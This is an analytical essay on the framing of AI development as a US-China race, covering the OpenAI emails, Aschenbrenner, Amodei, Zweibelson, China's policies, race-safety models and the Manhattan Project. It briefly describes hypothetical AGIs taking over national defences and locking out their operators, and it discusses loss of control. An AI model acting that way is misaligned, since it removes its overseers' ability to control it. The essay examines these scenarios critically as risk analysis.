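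Two of the founders eventually noticed this. In September 2017, during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one. But Musk wanted terms that would let him become a dictator himself if he chose to, and they thought it foolish to build such a company when other structures were available. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

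The emails come from *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), which OpenAI published to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to include and blacked out some passages, so they are better evidence of how the founders talked than of who behaved well. They are also poor evidence about DeepMind. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* reports that Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He said the staff were simply scientists who had opened their laboratories to Musk and others, who then abused this openness.

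Some of the emails express caution about winning. In January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on course for certain failure relative to Google. Brockman answered that the company's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that keeping it meant putting more effort into safety, since "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He didn't want OpenAI to destroy the world in a close race.

China first came up in July 2017, when Musk forwarded a newspaper article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit to government project, with the date of the last stage marked "??". By 2024, OpenAI was saying publicly that the United States had to remain the global leader in AI. Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war* describes Altman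 presenting the same case as a choice between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI".

### The free world and the CCP

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing China in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company fired him that April after he raised concerns about its security, according to Aalborg University's reading notes on the essays. He later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion.

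One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, but the American-led coalition had weapons twenty or thirty years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's twenty or thirty. He thinks a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

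The comparison works for battles but is weaker for domination, since the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, a difference Aschenbrenner addresses by imagining sensors that can find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile that gets through. As he points out, none of this needs magic, but every part of a rival's nuclear force would have to fail at once, and Fearon's doubts apply to that requirement.

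Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to keep their lead in ideas by default, but he thought China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing the laboratories' methods. Poor security would make the theft easy. Much of the essay is therefore about computer chips, electricity and laboratory security.

Aschenbrenner describes the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in strong moral language. He lists its crimes, from the deaths under Mao to the detention of a million Uyghurs, and writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". He says that he doesn't know what the CCP intends and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence, but he wouldn't bet on it, given the history of similar dictatorships.

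He thinks a treaty is unrealistic while the race is close because each side would have too much to gain by cheating. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking an agreement. Each side would know this about the other, so the agreement would be unstable even if neither wanted to break it.

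Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it becomes clear that the United States will win, whereas the dragon in Revelation is offered none. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He wants to make this offer partly to stop a losing side from attacking in desperation.

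A long lead also matters because the leader can use some of it for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that it could still control its systems, while one two months ahead would almost certainly rush on. Aschenbrenner says that a narrow American win would probably be "a pyrrhic victory". The danger he describes comes from the closeness of the race as well as the character of the rival.

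In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) observes that Aschenbrenner's forecasts all converge on a single decisive event. In an interview, Aschenbrenner said the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives". Those stakes sound like those of a final battle, though the deal he proposes would let the CCP survive.

### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would try to get ahead in AI, even temporarily, by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei called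 this an "entente strategy". Tegmark writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

Amodei's plan involves an adversary and a hoped-for victory, but he wants to win by offering the adversary benefits that make surrender attractive. He modelled the offer on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

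In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei still wanted democracies to lead. He compared selling chips to the CCP with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the casings. But he now ranked those who might use AI to seize power, putting the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He denied any animus towards China and said he put the CCP first because China combines skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state.

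Amodei compares armed democracies to an immune system, which is necessary but can turn on the body. He would let them use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He puts the words "good" and "bad" in quotation marks when describing actors. He is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, but thinks it may be possible on biological weapons, because dictators don't want huge terrorist attacks either.

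Amodei also objects to a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk, which he associates with extreme demands that lack the evidence to justify them. Yet in his own essay he promises "a battle plan" to defeat the risks. He also considers an argument that people may be unable to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. If so, the conflict with autocracies would be much harder to settle by a bargain, because their governments would have to change or go. He presents this as a stronger version of his position and does not clearly adopt it.

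By September 2026, Amodei was urging AI companies to slow down while still asking Washington to keep chips from China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

### The race in official language

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). Altman had used the same comparison nine years earlier for a project to beat Google. The comparison suits a weapon that one country has to build before an enemy does better than it suits a product that many private companies are selling to the public.

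The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan compares AI competition to the space race and says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain wide economic and military benefits. A country can lose that kind of race and carry on, as the Soviet Union did for more than twenty years after the American moon landing.

In September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump used the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was leading China and everyone else and would stay ahead. The slogan resembles the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but it leaves open what the winner would gain and for how long. Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

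The politicians sound more confident than the theorists, and their reasons are more ordinary. They want jobs, profits, military strength and influence over technical standards. They describe China as a competitor to beat, and their case doesn't depend on China being evil.

### A philosophy for the last war

Ben Zweibelson comes closest to describing a final battle, and he does so deliberately. His February 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" so that what he calls the Free World can win the AGI race and survive the result.

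Zweibelson takes the idea from Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who wrote an introduction to a 1968 edition of Carl von Clausewitz's *On War*. Clausewitz treated war as something states use repeatedly for political ends, as Western military doctrine still does. Rapoport contrasted this with eschatological philosophies of war, whose believers expect history to lead inevitably to a last war that settles every dispute and abolishes war itself. Some of these believers are religious and expect Armageddon, while others are Marxists who expect a world revolution.

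Zweibelson thinks AGI could make a last war actually possible, and that soldiers might never leave their barracks to fight it. In what he calls a phantasmal war, an AGI attacks a society's shared sense of reality with convincing fakes, cyberattacks and financial chaos. People can no longer tell what is true or whether anybody has attacked them, and they might not know even afterward that a war had happened.

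He opens with a scenario in which OpenAI announces an early AGI in late 2026, and American policy forbids any AGI to harm a human being. China announces its own in 2027, built mostly through theft and reverse engineering. The US government seizes control of OpenAI's system, and the two countries enter an "AI Cold War" in which both prepare for war while growing enormously rich. The American AGI insists that only it can stop the Chinese one, and on 27 May 2030 it takes over the country's defences. Within twelve hours, the Chinese AGI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds. The two machines destroy each other, unseen by humans, along with nearly all advanced technology. No one is directly harmed and neither side is sure who won, but humanity is back to seventeenth-century conditions.

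Zweibelson's scenario ends in one decisive encounter between two sides. The Chinese AGI strikes because waiting looks more dangerous, just as the Terrans do in de Garis's story. But the scenario contradicts the case for racing that Zweibelson makes elsewhere, where he writes that there is no way to regain military parity with a rival that wins the race. In the scenario, America reaches AGI first but gains no lasting advantage, because China catches up in about a year and the two AGIs then coexist for around three.

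The ending also doesn't fit Rapoport's category well. An eschatological war is supposed to lead to a better world, or at least one without war, and people in the seventeenth century fought many wars. Rapoport's cataclysmic philosophy, in which war befalls people like a fire or an epidemic, fits Zweibelson's scenario better. It would also suggest a policy of trying to prevent the war rather than win it.

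A second scenario, near the end of the article, begins with AI curing 423 kinds of cancer and helping to restore sight to the blind, hearing to the deaf and movement to people with spinal injuries. Isaiah 35 promises almost the same cures in the same order when God comes to save his people, though Zweibelson does not mention the passage and may not have had it in mind. Then China moves against Taiwan, where 80% of the population mysteriously stops wanting to resist, and Russia sets off four nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and its NATO allies switch on an AGI defence system, which locks its operators out a week later.

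Zweibelson also attributes a belief in a final battle to the enemy. He says that Chinese communists would use AGI to hasten the world revolution that Marxism predicts, and that their beliefs, like those of Islamic State, are incompatible with Western freedom. He bases this on Marxist theory and doesn't examine what Chinese leaders have said about AI. If he is wrong about them, his own side could adopt an apocalyptic philosophy to counter one that its rival doesn't hold.

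He is less sure of his own side than this suggests. He allows that China might spread prosperity if it won, and warns that the Free World could win the race and get a "ring-side ticket to its own destruction", because the AGI might turn on whoever built it. He also worries that a country about to lose might launch a nuclear first strike. His recommendations are mostly conventional: export controls, sanctions, better security, data centres on American soil, and a lead of one or two years, since three to six months may not be enough. He considers an agreement like the one that limits nuclear weapons, which would have to be in place before anyone built an AGI, but doubts that authoritarian governments would accept real restrictions.

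### How many of the six features do they share?

| Feature | OpenAI emails | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | US official statements | Zweibelson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moral sides | Yes at first; by 2017 a founder was also a danger | Yes | Partly: democracies and AI companies are threats too | Weak: a national competitor | Yes, until AGI turns on both |
| One decisive encounter | The first AGI | The intelligence explosion, perhaps with a world war | A critical period of several years | A race | Yes, though people may not notice it |
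| An enemy who cannot be bargained with | Not claimed | Only until the United States is clearly winning | No: the coalition offers benefits | Not claimed | Mostly |
| A permanent result | Feared, as a dictatorship | Yes, if a dictator wins | Feared, as a global dictatorship | Implied by Trump's slogan | Yes, in theory |
| A foretold victory | No | No | No, though he thinks the odds are good | Trump predicts a continued lead | No |
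| A set role for human beings | Scientists who must get there first | Guarding secrets and building data centres | Arming democracies and restraining them | Building quickly | Preparing beforehand, then watching |

Aschenbrenner's and Zweibelson's texts have the most features of the final-battle motif. The official statements have the fewest, although they use the word "race" most freely. None of the writers can promise victory. Musk told his team in 2015 that he liked their odds, but just over two years later he predicted certain failure.

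The religious texts and the AI essays also differ on whose victory would be permanent. In the Zoroastrian books and Revelation, good defeats evil permanently. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator's victory would be permanent, because machines would police the population and nobody could rebel. The American victory he hopes for would bring "a semblance of stability", which people would have to keep working to maintain. Amodei is closer to the religious pattern when he hopes for a lasting democratic advantage, but most of his 2026 essay is about avoiding a permanent defeat.

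Aschenbrenner and Amodei also differ from Qumran's Sons of Light, who offer Belial no bargain, in proposing one to the rival. Both treat the rival as a government with interests that would accept a good enough offer once it knew it couldn't win. The terms are one-sided, and a proud government might refuse them, but a writer who thought the enemy was evil by nature would have no reason to make the offer.

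These writers mostly argue as strategists do about any powerful weapon, citing lead times, factories, theft and the temptation to strike first. Such arguments can be wrong, but none of them depends on the idea of Armageddon. The religious pattern is clearest in the writers' descriptions of the two sides and weakest in their proposals about chips.

### The case for a free society's lead

The best argument that it matters who leads is that AI could make a bad government impossible to remove, which would be much worse than any dictatorship so far. This argument doesn't require a final battle or even a particularly wicked enemy. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Soldiers decline to fire on a crowd, officials leak documents, and generals change sides. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit, because machines could do the watching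 and the shooting. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient army would end the threat of the coups and revolts that have brought down so many governments.

A balance of power wouldn't solve this. Amodei points out that even if several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with.

Aschenbrenner's argument does not require the free side to be good, or its leaders to be wiser than China's. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants a society that can experiment and correct its mistakes. On this view, the most valuable thing about a free country is that its people can find out they were wrong and remove the leaders responsible.

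That reasoning supports a free society's lead only while the society stays free. AI would weaken the checks on an elected government too, because a few people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei recognizes this and wants legal limits, perhaps a constitutional amendment. Sutskever and Brockman made the same point about OpenAI when they refused to build a company that Musk could control alone.

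The case for a free society's lead also assumes that people can control what they build. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, or humans may lose control of AI altogether. Good government helps with the third only if it leads to more careful work. Aschenbrenner's best reason for wanting a two-year lead is that the leader would have time to be careful, and he admits that a country two months ahead would not. The case is therefore weakest in a close race, when the society's leaders would feel the most pressure to act on it.

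## Is the rival racing, and does treating it as an enemy raise the risk?

The case for racing assumes that a rival is racing too, or soon will be. In American writing the rival is nearly always China, which does compete in AI. Its companies release some of the best models that anyone can download, and its government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. But there is little public evidence that China's government is racing to AGI in the narrower sense of directing money, chips and scientists towards building it first.

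### China's plans for AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs "at least two competitors trying to win." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh contends that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that almost everyone who promotes its stronger forms is in the West. He says there is a race to AGI, but it is between American companies.

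Chinese policy documents mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to get factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, partly because the population is ageing. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which made many countries richer without letting the first country lock out the rest. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more naturally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

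Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They see present methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that an AI would need a body and experience of the physical world to be general.

How China uses its resources is better evidence of whether it is racing than what its officials write. The government has not pooled the country's advanced chips, which it would need to do for a serious state project. Leading Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to copy, which would be odd if the country expected a small lead to decide everything. Low spending is weaker evidence that China is not racing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over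 three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. But American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so China might spend little even if it wanted to race.

Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans describe AGI as a heroic story in which one lab reaches a frontier and opens a new era for humanity. He doesn't see "that kind of epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. If he is right, the final-battle motif is largely absent in China, the country American writers cast as the enemy.

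Other evidence suggests that China is racing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite China's commitment of 1 trillion yuan to AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese authorities warned leading AI specialists not to visit the United States, where officials might detain them or press them for secrets. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones, as The Next Web reported. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and another between the superpowers.

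These facts show companies with large ambitions and a government that regards AI as strategically important. They are also what one would expect if China wanted to stay close behind the leader and sell a lot of useful software. A secret state project is possible and would not appear in a five-year plan, but it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it might start if it came to believe the American story.

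### Who benefits from the story

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, studies this sort of advocacy and treats technology companies as power brokers in US-China relations. One of the co-authors presented much of the paper's evidence in the publication *Transformer*.

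Companies have cited the race with China when asking for many different things. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright. In 2017, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

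Politicians of both US parties describe AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home. It cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the language mainly to securitisation, the process by which officials and commentators turn a subject into a matter of national security.

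None of this refutes the race narrative, since a company can profit from a true story. But people who accept the narrative can still draw opposite conclusions about policy. Anthropic argues that America must win and should therefore keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, also wants America to win but concludes that it should sell them there. Researchers and officials who sincerely expected AGI soon also had considerable influence on the Biden administration's chip controls. Several of them came from think tanks worried about catastrophic risks, and "fiction" describes their fears less accurately than it describes Altman's 2017 claim.

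### How enmity reduces safety

If China isn't racing, treating it as an enemy might make it start, or make a race more reckless once one is under way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of the second danger. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

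Each team values building a working AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the follower stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its prospects are worth about *s* − *d*. Overtaking therefore pays if

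*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's level of care can thus be as high as *d*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it is any higher, the follower has a reason to overtake, and the leader has to cut back. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and suggest that real teams might reach such a point gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other. The table shows the result for a lead of 0.2.

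| Enmity | Leader's safety | Value to the follower of staying behind | Value to the follower of overtaking | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

In each row the follower gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stop cutting corners. The risk falls from 80% to zero when only the teams' feelings about losing change and their skills stay the same.

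The paper gives both teams the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. If America leads, the relevant enmity is how bad China's leaders think an American victory would be for them. In this model, Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs would make the race safer if Beijing believed it. An American promise to use superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party would make the race more dangerous.

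The formula also partly supports the case for racing, because a longer lead reduces the risk as much as lower enmity does. But one policy can change both. If chip controls double the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also convince the follower that defeat would be twice as bad, enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the risk stays at 50%.

Extra competitors usually raise the risk, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the paper's formula gives risks of 67% and 83%. Knowing teams' capabilities can also raise the risk. Two teams that knew neither their own capability nor the other's would run a risk of only 50%, because neither could tell that the other was close behind. Openness may therefore fail to calm a race, though Armstrong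 and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also stop teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

Nobody knows how to measure a lead of 0.2 or an enmity of 0.4, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model treats enmity as fixed and leaves out governments, treaties, spies and war. It assumes that all care slows a team down, but a commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety just to make an AI that works. Enmity in the model stops at 1, though some people might go further and prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

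That possibility is more plausible than it sounds. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. About two months earlier, Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

### Losing the race, starting a war or losing control

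Armstrong and colleagues take the race as given. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether a country that considers only its own interests should enter a race. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them as the argument goes on.

| What happens | Value to a country, as supporters of racing see it | Value after the revisions |
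|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the original values, racing is better whatever the rival does, because it scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sensible players end up with a result that both dislike. With the revised values, racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, but restraint is the better reply to restraint. This is a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. Taken literally, the numbers would make restraint the better choice whenever the chance that the rival would hold back exceeded one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers means much. Even so, with the revised values the best choice depends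 on whether China is likely to hold back, so the evidence about China matters to the decision.

The revisions depend on how much the winner would gain and on the dangers of defeat, war and loss of control. Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also describe these three dangers.

A leading country might still lose the race because a rival can so easily steal or copy its work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how large a lead a country would need for a decisive strategic advantage. If each new generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a country might need to be fifteen generations ahead, rather than one, to dominate the rest.

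Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could open a gap of fifteen generations in a few months. But a country gains an advantage only if it still controls the AI, and it would be most likely to lose control during an intelligence explosion. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, likewise argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

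War becomes more likely because the losing side has a motive to attack before it falls too far behind. AI could also speed up nuclear decisions until leaders had no time to check whether an alarm was false. Governments would struggle to judge the balance of power, since they can count missiles but can't measure an AI's abilities, and both sides might go to war expecting to win. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the start of such an escalation, in which tighter American controls push a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan.

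Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over AI. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and bombing data centres might not stop the other side's programme. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most tempted to attack if it could see the other side's intelligence explosion happening.

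Loss of control is a new danger, because an AI system might have aims of its own and a missile does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from Carlsmith that compares the level of ability up to which developers can build AI safely at a given time with the level they have actually reached. Developers can use tests to detect when the second level is about to pass the first, but this helps only if they can then stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a race, by making it harder to stop, reduces the value of the research as well as the time available for it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

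Supporters of racing answer that researchers learn most about safety from the most advanced systems, which can also help with the work. This is a fair point about technical problems, but it applies less to laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however capable the systems are.

Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's argument in Situational Awareness that a long lead gives time for safety work. They reply that this is true only if the government is willing to use the time that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is worried about misaligned AI.

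A harder objection is that the rival might race whatever one does. Restraint would then leave most of the danger in place and let the rival win. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that a supporter of racing must show that trying to build a decisive AI is America's best option even after its rivals have reacted. *China won't win the AI race* accepts that such an argument can work if nobody can coordinate, but only under carefully chosen assumptions, and it treats such a race as something to regret and escape from.

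Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country can be certain its rival will race regardless, because its own behaviour affects what the rival does. They don't say what a country should do if it did have that certainty. Their argument is persuasive about China today, when the evidence of a state race is so weak. It would be much less persuasive if Beijing began to gather its chips and scientists in secret.

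The alternatives also have problems. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but if defences against sabotage improved, the only threat left would be missiles. They prefer agreements with inspections and penalties. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but as methods improve, developers may need less hardware, which would make inspection harder.

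Rendall and colleagues suggest the more modest step of giving safety research away. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet launch by accident or by thieves would have harmed Americans too. Similarly, no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing safety methods requires no trust or inspectors, but a government would have to be sure that the methods didn't also make the rival's AI more capable.

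### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies made public moves toward restraint. Amodei urged the industry to slow down and, according to the Associated Press, asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

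Washington was unenthusiastic about Amodei's plan. The *New York Times* reported that Trump said a smart president was all anyone needed to rein in AI and replied with his slogan about winning. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script. Amodei still wanted chip controls, so a slowdown on his terms could easily look to Beijing like a way to protect an American lead. He thinks the controls are what make it safe for American companies to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead does allow more care, as he argues, but the benefit shrinks if the controls also make the follower more afraid of losing.

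The two governments' replies don't show that cooperation is impossible. Earlier in 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that both governments were considering official talks on AI. Washington also hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race for survival, since it has repeatedly relaxed its limits on chip sales to China.

There is also some evidence that hostile language weakens advocates of caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it fits the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh fears, in which a false story about a race helps to start a real one.

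### Competition and caution

In *How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, contrasted two ways of looking at powerful AI. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who controls the technology when it arrives, so the task is to help the right country or company develop it first. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that someone's carelessness makes everyone lose, so the task is to reduce haste and help rivals cooperate.

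Karnofsky thought the competition frame and the caution frame were both partly right, but they often imply opposite actions. Speeding up a responsible laboratory looks helpful in the competition frame, but in the caution frame it looks harmful because it puts pressure on everyone else.

Karnofsky expected people to give competition too much weight, because helping good people beat bad people is more exciting than preventing an accident, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good ones are. Focusing on competition is also more profitable, since it leads people to build companies and advanced technology. He offered no experiment to support any of this, but the advertisements and contracts that Transformer describes fit it well. Karnofsky has also had ties to the competitors. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

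A story in the competition frame resembles a final battle because it has two sides and an enemy. The stakes can be just as high in the caution frame without any enemy, only people making mistakes under pressure. Many warnings about AI use the caution frame, so a writer who turns them into a fight with China is adding an enemy that wasn't in the original.

### The race against a German bomb

Altman and the US-China Commission both took the Manhattan Project as their model for building AGI. The project is also the best-documented case of scientists racing to build a decisive weapon before a hated enemy could.

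The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the scientists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees from Hitler. They assumed Germany had started early and might be ahead.

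Germany had a uranium project, but for nearly the whole of the race only the United States was trying to build a bomb. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. That June, Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the work continued as a small programme to build a reactor. The United States set up the Manhattan Project the same summer, and it came to employ more than 100,000 people. The German effort never had more than a fraction of its staff or money and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

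The Allies did not confirm until November 1944 that Germany was far from having a bomb, when an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, recalled in *Alsos* (1947) telling an officer how wonderful it was that America would not need to use its own bomb. The officer replied that America would use such a weapon if it had one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, resigned at the end of 1944 because the German threat was his only reason for being there. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience at that time. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he explained why others stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with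 Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Although the physicist Robert Wilson held a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's effect on civilisation, he said years later that it hadn't occurred to him to stop when Germany surrendered.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also considered the Soviet Union an enemy, and testified in 1954 that he had done so since about two weeks after taking charge. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though only Rotblat reported that remark.

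It was reasonable for the scientists to start, because they could not know in 1939 or 1942 what German officials would decide, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. The case therefore supports people who want insurance against a Chinese project that nobody can see. The later mistake was that the bomb project had no procedure for checking whether its original reason still held, and by the time anyone could check, there were other reasons to continue. An AI company that was founded to stop Google and now talks about stopping China has changed rivals in a similar way.

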